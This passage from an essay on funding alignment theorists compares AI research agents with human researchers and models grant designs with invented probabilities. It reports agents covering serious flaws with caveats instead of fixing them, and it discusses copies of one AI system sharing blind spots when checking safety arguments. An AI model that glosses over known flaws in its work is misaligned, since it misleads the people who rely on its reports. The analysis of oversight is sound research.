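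For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the best agent method closed more of the gap to a perfect score than theirs did. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

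The agents' scores kept rising even though the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. When a test gives quick and fairly reliable feedback, a funder may make more progress by paying for many cheap attempts than by protecting a few people for years.

Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, giving them six days and $3,000 of AI usage each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews found serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning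 the research. Both finished with more than half of their budgets unspent.

An AI agent has no job to lose, so the result suggests that removing the threat of dismissal isn't enough to produce good exploration, which also takes judgement about when an idea has failed and what to try next. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two empirical projects and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat on one of the projects with a different model gave similar results.

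Mathematics falls between these cases, because a computer can check a proof but not whether the theorem was worth proving. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (March 2026) describes agents that work on the theory of algorithms. They were good at combining and refining known techniques but struggled to produce new concepts, and they often patched a flawed argument when a change of direction would have been better. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The limits described in March may therefore already be out of date, at least for problems that can be stated precisely.

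This could make the crisp part of an alignment theorist's job much faster. A theorist who once spent six months discovering that a definition led to a contradiction might find out in a week. That would weaken the case for long protection, since bad ideas would fail sooner. It would also leave more time for the fuzzy part, which is choosing definitions and assumptions that describe real AI systems. Theorists may also need more money, since one agent running all year at $4 an hour costs about $35,000, or 29 per cent of a $120,000 salary.

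In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. AI systems could then do much of that work, including work on making conceptual research safe to automate too. If the plan works, human theorists will be most useful in the next few years, which favours hiring many of them now over supporting a few until 2031.

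Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it will be so simple. Training AI systems to win human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of the same system may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each check of a safety argument has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw. Five independent checks would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five checks that share a blind spot would all miss it one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, at a later stage of automation, people will act rather like a funding body assessing the results of a grant.

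People will do that job badly if they have never worked on such problems. This gives funders another reason to support human theorists even if AI systems soon write most of the proofs. Theorists with different approaches could provide the independent checks that copies of one system can't. Funders who want these checks should choose theorists who disagree with one another and judge them partly on the errors they find in other people's work.

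### Three ways to spend $3 million

At $120,000 a year per theorist, $3 million pays for 25 years of work. A funder could give 25 people one-year grants or five people five-year posts. It could also stage the support, with a lenient review early on and a stricter one later.

One staged plan is to hire six theorists for three years, which costs $2.16 million. After 18 months, reviewers ask only whether each theorist is working seriously and learning from failures. After three years, reviewers apply a stricter standard and choose three theorists to keep for another two years, at a cost of $720,000. The other three get four months' pay while they look for work, which uses the last $120,000.

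To compare the plans, suppose three in ten research agendas are sound and nobody can tell which at the start. Each year, a sound agenda has a 20 per cent chance of producing a major result, meaning one that would actually help make AI systems safe. It can produce only one such result. The table gives the expected number of major results both when theorists can succeed from the first year and when they first need two years of groundwork. The probabilities are all invented, and the table assumes everyone passes the lenient review.

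| Plan | Success possible from year one | Two years of groundwork first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 one-year grants | 1.50 | 0 |
| Five five-year posts | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Staged, strict review no better than chance | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Staged, strict review always right | 1.21 | 0.87 |

One-year grants do much better than five-year posts if no groundwork is needed, because 25 agendas are more likely than five to include several sound ones. But the grants produce nothing if groundwork takes two years and nobody renews them. A funder should prefer the grants only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that theorists can succeed without groundwork.

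Even then, the case for one-year grants depends on finding 25 good people. Suppose the five best candidates have a 30 per cent chance of a sound agenda and the next 20 have a 10 per cent chance. The grants would yield 0.70 major results, fewer than the 1.01 from giving the best five secure posts. Alignment theory is a small field, so this is a real possibility. Applications also take time. If grantees spend two months of the year applying for their next grant, the figure of 1.50 falls to about 1.25.

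Short timelines favor the grants if theorists can succeed from year one, because the grants then produce all of their expected 1.50 results in the first year, compared with 0.30 from the five posts. If groundwork takes two years, no plan that starts at the end of 2026 produces anything before 2029, which would be too late if OpenAI meets its target and human theory then stops mattering.

The staged plan's value depends on how well its strict review works. With two years of groundwork, the plan beats five fixed posts if reviewers keep at least 72 per cent of the sound agendas that have not yet succeeded, whereas chance would keep half. If reviewers can't judge theory, it would be better to leave researchers alone for the full five years.

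Reviewers could judge better by looking at more than publications. At the lenient review, a theorist could explain which ideas they had dropped and why, which someone who had been idle for a year would find hard to fake. At the strict review, outside mathematicians could check the proofs while people who build AI systems assess the assumptions. Theorists could also say in advance what discovery would make them abandon the agenda. The strict review would still be harsher than HHMI's second review, because it would end support for half of the theorists, compared with 28 per cent of HHMI investigators. A funder with more money could be more patient.

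### Secure posts or short grants?

The best argument for long, secure support is that the hardest questions in alignment theory don't divide into milestones, so a funder who expects a paper every few months will get papers on easier questions. Azoulay and Li cite a grant from the US National Science Foundation with the vague title "concrete computational complexity". Ronald Rivest and two colleagues used it to develop the RSA algorithm, which made secure commerce on the internet possible. Theory of this kind needs little money, and one success can justify funding many projects that fail.

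RSA is an awkward example for supporters of job security, though, because Rivest was a young assistant professor working on an ordinary grant. Other cryptographers could also start trying to break the algorithm as soon as they saw it. The example is good evidence that funders should sometimes pay for theory without an obvious use, but not that theorists need five years of protection to produce it.

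Supporters of short grants can argue that long-term funding is most dangerous where nobody can check the work. A biologist who follows a bad idea will eventually get results that contradict it, but a theorist can follow one for a whole career. Regular applications at least force theorists to explain their work to outsiders. Short grants also let a funder respond to events. An agenda that looked sensible in 2026 may be pointless by 2028 because AI systems have changed or can do the work themselves, and money promised until 2031 can't go to a better idea.

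That argument assumes funders can recognise the better idea. If they can't, frequent reviews will mostly reward theorists who write persuasive applications or choose problems with quick results. Reviewing theorists more often gives funders more chances to act on new information, but also more chances to drop a sound agenda before it has had time to work.

The choice also depends on what a theorist is trying to do. Someone with a well-developed agenda may need only a year or two of money to finish a proof. Someone starting on an unfamiliar question needs longer, but has the least to show a funder. Long support for everyone would be hard to justify now, because HHMI's effect is in doubt and results might come too late. But a field that offers only one-year grants will rarely attract people to questions that take two years to understand. A few staged posts for new questions, alongside short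 grants for work already under way, would be a reasonable bet if the funder can find reviewers who are better than chance at judging theory.
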